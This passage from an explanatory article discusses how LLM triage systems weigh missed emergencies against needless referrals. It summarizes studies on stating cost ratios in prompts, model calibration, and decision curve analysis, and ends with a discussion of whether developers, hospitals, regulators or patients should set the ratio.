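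Another limitation is that the 64 emergencies are variants of the same four vignettes, so an AUROC of 0.95–0.99 mostly means that the models can distinguish an asthma attack and ketoacidosis from 32 less urgent vignettes. Counting the textbook emergencies and the borderline cases as emergencies too lowered the AUROC to 0.88–0.94.

Most of the models were also poorly calibrated. This doesn't affect the AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, but it changes how a recovered ratio should be interpreted. Suppose a model refers patients when it estimates at least a 30% probability of an emergency, but only 10% of the patients it rates at 30% really have one. The method gives a ratio of 2.3 to 1, but patients at that threshold actually make nine needless trips for each emergency caught. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could avoid this problem by having clinicians review a sample of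 local cases, then choosing the threshold with the lowest total cost on that sample. They note that the threshold would need updating if the relation between stated and true risk changed.

Newer models also still differ in ability. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three of them on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. ChatGPT-5.5 also had the lowest rate of over-triage, at 5% of all responses compared with 7% for each of the others, although that difference could be due to chance. If the models differed only in their cost ratios, the one that under-triaged least should have over-triaged most.

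### Telling a model what errors cost

If an unstated ratio causes some of the errors, stating one should help. Yamin and colleagues added a cost for each kind of error to the prompt and told the model to minimize the expected cost. They tried seven ratios, which ranged from treating a missed emergency as a hundredth as bad as a needless referral to treating it as 100 times as bad.

With ratios of 5 or 10, GPT-5-mini with reasoning caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals. The paper doesn't specify whether the 50% is a relative increase or percentage points. Across all the models, the decisions covered most of the range between referring few patients and catching nearly every emergency.

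How closely a model followed the stated ratio depended on the model and on how much it reasoned. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed it closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their thresholds when they answered without reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved their thresholds in the right direction, but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Stating the threshold itself, such as 0.09 instead of a ratio of 10, gave similar results.

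In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) got a much less encouraging result. They gave four models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman had a high or low risk of developing diabetes. The prompt stated, in one of three wordings, how many times worse one error was than the other. A model should lean more toward "high" when a missed case goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and more toward "low" when a false alarm goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a missed case.

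Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed both tests. The two larger models, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, passed with the original wording but failed with either paraphrase. Many of the failing combinations moved the same way whichever error became more costly, as if they were reacting to the bigger number but not to which error it applied to. With one wording, Qwen-2.5-32B even moved toward "low" when missed cases became more costly.

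The models did have the necessary information. The researchers could use the models' internal activity to predict diabetes about as well as standard statistical methods do, and to tell which error the prompt called worse. When the prompt gave no costs, all four models leaned toward answering "high". They caught 88–98% of the women who developed diabetes but also flagged 51–72% of those who didn't. ChatGPT Health showed the opposite tendency with emergencies.

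In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had models of very different strength decide whether to test patients for chronic kidney disease. The instructions set a threshold for the probability of disease at 5%, 10%, 20% or 33%, and expressed it in one of three equivalent ways. For a threshold of 10%, the prompt could state the threshold directly, describe a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not.

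Smolin and Wilder illustrate the probability thresholds at which three models act. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three, came closest to the instructed thresholds and was largely unaffected by how the instructions were worded. Qwen3 32B and the small Gemma 3 4B followed the instructed thresholds less closely, and their thresholds changed when equivalent instructions were worded differently. Models often used a higher threshold when the decision was presented as a bet.

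Capability is therefore one likely reason the triage and diabetes studies disagree. Liu and colleagues used models from 2024, while Yamin and colleagues used models from 2025 and 2026. Reasoning is another. To apply a ratio of 10, a model has to estimate the risk and compare it with a threshold of 1/11. Liu and colleagues read each answer from the model's first word, so the model couldn't write out these steps first. Some of the newer models also ignored the ratio when they answered without reasoning. The prompts differed too, since only Yamin and colleagues told the model to minimize expected cost. Running the newer models on the diabetes records, with and without reasoning, would show how much each factor contributes.

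Yamin and colleagues' method assumes that the probability a model states is a good measure of what it acts on. Smolin and Wilder also tested this assumption. They combined a model's answers to up to 16 different prompts about each case to infer one underlying estimate. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers over 90% as well as the underlying estimate did. Wilder worked on both papers, so this support isn't fully independent. But when two other models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. A probability stated in one conversation may therefore differ from the one behind a decision in another, which makes a recovered ratio less precise.

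### Reporting results across cost ratios

People who disagree about the ratio can still use the same evaluation if it reports results for each ratio. *Decision curve analysis*, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, does this by calculating the *net benefit* of a set of decisions. For *N* patients and a threshold *p*\*, it is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N} \times \frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

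The last fraction is one divided by the cost ratio. If a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as a needless referral, ten needless referrals cancel out the benefit of catching one emergency. The evaluator plots net benefit against the threshold and compares the curve with those for referring everyone and referring no one.

The main comparison had 576 responses, 64 of them for emergencies. ChatGPT Health made 31 correct referrals and about 50 needless ones. The last column below shows a model at the worse end of the other models' ranges, with 60 correct referrals and 143 needless ones.

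| Cost ratio | Threshold | Refer no one | Refer everyone | ChatGPT Health | Model with 94% caught, 28% needlessly referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | −77.8 | −3.3 | −14.4 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 0 | −6.7 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 9.2 |

The figures are net emergencies caught per 100 patients. At any ratio above 14, including 20, sending every patient to the emergency department would have been better than following ChatGPT Health. At a ratio of 1, referring no one would have been better than following either system.

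This table keeps each system's decisions fixed. To let them vary, the evaluator would apply each threshold in turn to a model that reports probabilities, or state each ratio in the prompt for a model that follows instructions. A model that ranks patients well but states the wrong probabilities then loses net benefit, although its AUROC stays the same.

Net benefit also depends on how common emergencies are. They made up 11% of the responses here, but are probably much rarer among people who write to a chatbot. If the share were 1% and the error rates stayed the same, referring no one would be better than following ChatGPT Health at a ratio of 10. It would even be better than following a model that caught every emergency but needlessly referred 12% of other patients. Real non-emergencies may be easier to recognize than those in the vignettes, which would lower the rate of needless referrals.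 An evaluator should therefore draw the curve from cases similar to those the system's users actually bring to it.

### Who should set the ratio

The people who could choose the ratio bear different losses. The patient suffers most from a missed emergency and also loses time and perhaps money on a needless trip. A clinician understands both outcomes, but her stated thresholds can imply values she would reject, as with tuberculosis. A hospital has to manage a crowded emergency department. A payer saves money whenever a patient doesn't go in, and bears little of the harm if the patient needed to. A developer is more likely to be sued over a missed emergency than over a needless referral.

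The argument for local choice is that a needless trip is a greater burden in some places than in others. It may mean an hour in a nearby waiting room or a day's travel, and it may take a bed that someone else needs. A hospital can also check the model's probabilities against its own cases, which a developer can't do for every site.

Individual circumstances matter for the same reason. A needless trip does more harm to a patient who has no transport or insurance, so a somewhat higher threshold for advising one could be right for him. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested barriers to care as a possible source of bias, and found no significant effect on the advice in borderline cases. A relative's remark that the symptoms are probably nothing doesn't change the harm either error would do, so it should affect the advice only as far as it is evidence about the illness. In the borderline cases, the recommendation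 changed 13% of the time when there was a comment of this kind, compared with 3% when there wasn't.

The argument for a safe default is that many conversations involve no hospital or clinician. A frightened person at home can't be expected to choose a cost ratio before asking about chest pain, so the advice will depend on whatever the developer has built in. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system without stated priorities ask for them or apply a clearly stated default that favors safety. A fixed default also protects patients from an operator who would set the ratio low to save money.

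Being "safe" still requires deciding how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital needlessly. If it is 100 times worse, the system sends anyone whose chance of an emergency is above about 1%. Among people at that threshold, it sends 99 to hospital needlessly for each emergency it catches. Emergency departments would fill up, and users might learn to ignore the advice.

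The two approaches can work together. Developers could publish a default ratio along with a decision curve, and hospitals could change the ratio within limits set by a medical regulator. Payers could supply information about costs but shouldn't choose the ratio alone, because they save money when patients stay at home. Patients could adjust it within the same limits, provided the system explains the effect. For example, before the man with the tight chest chooses a lower ratio, he should know that it could change his advice from going to hospital to staying at home.
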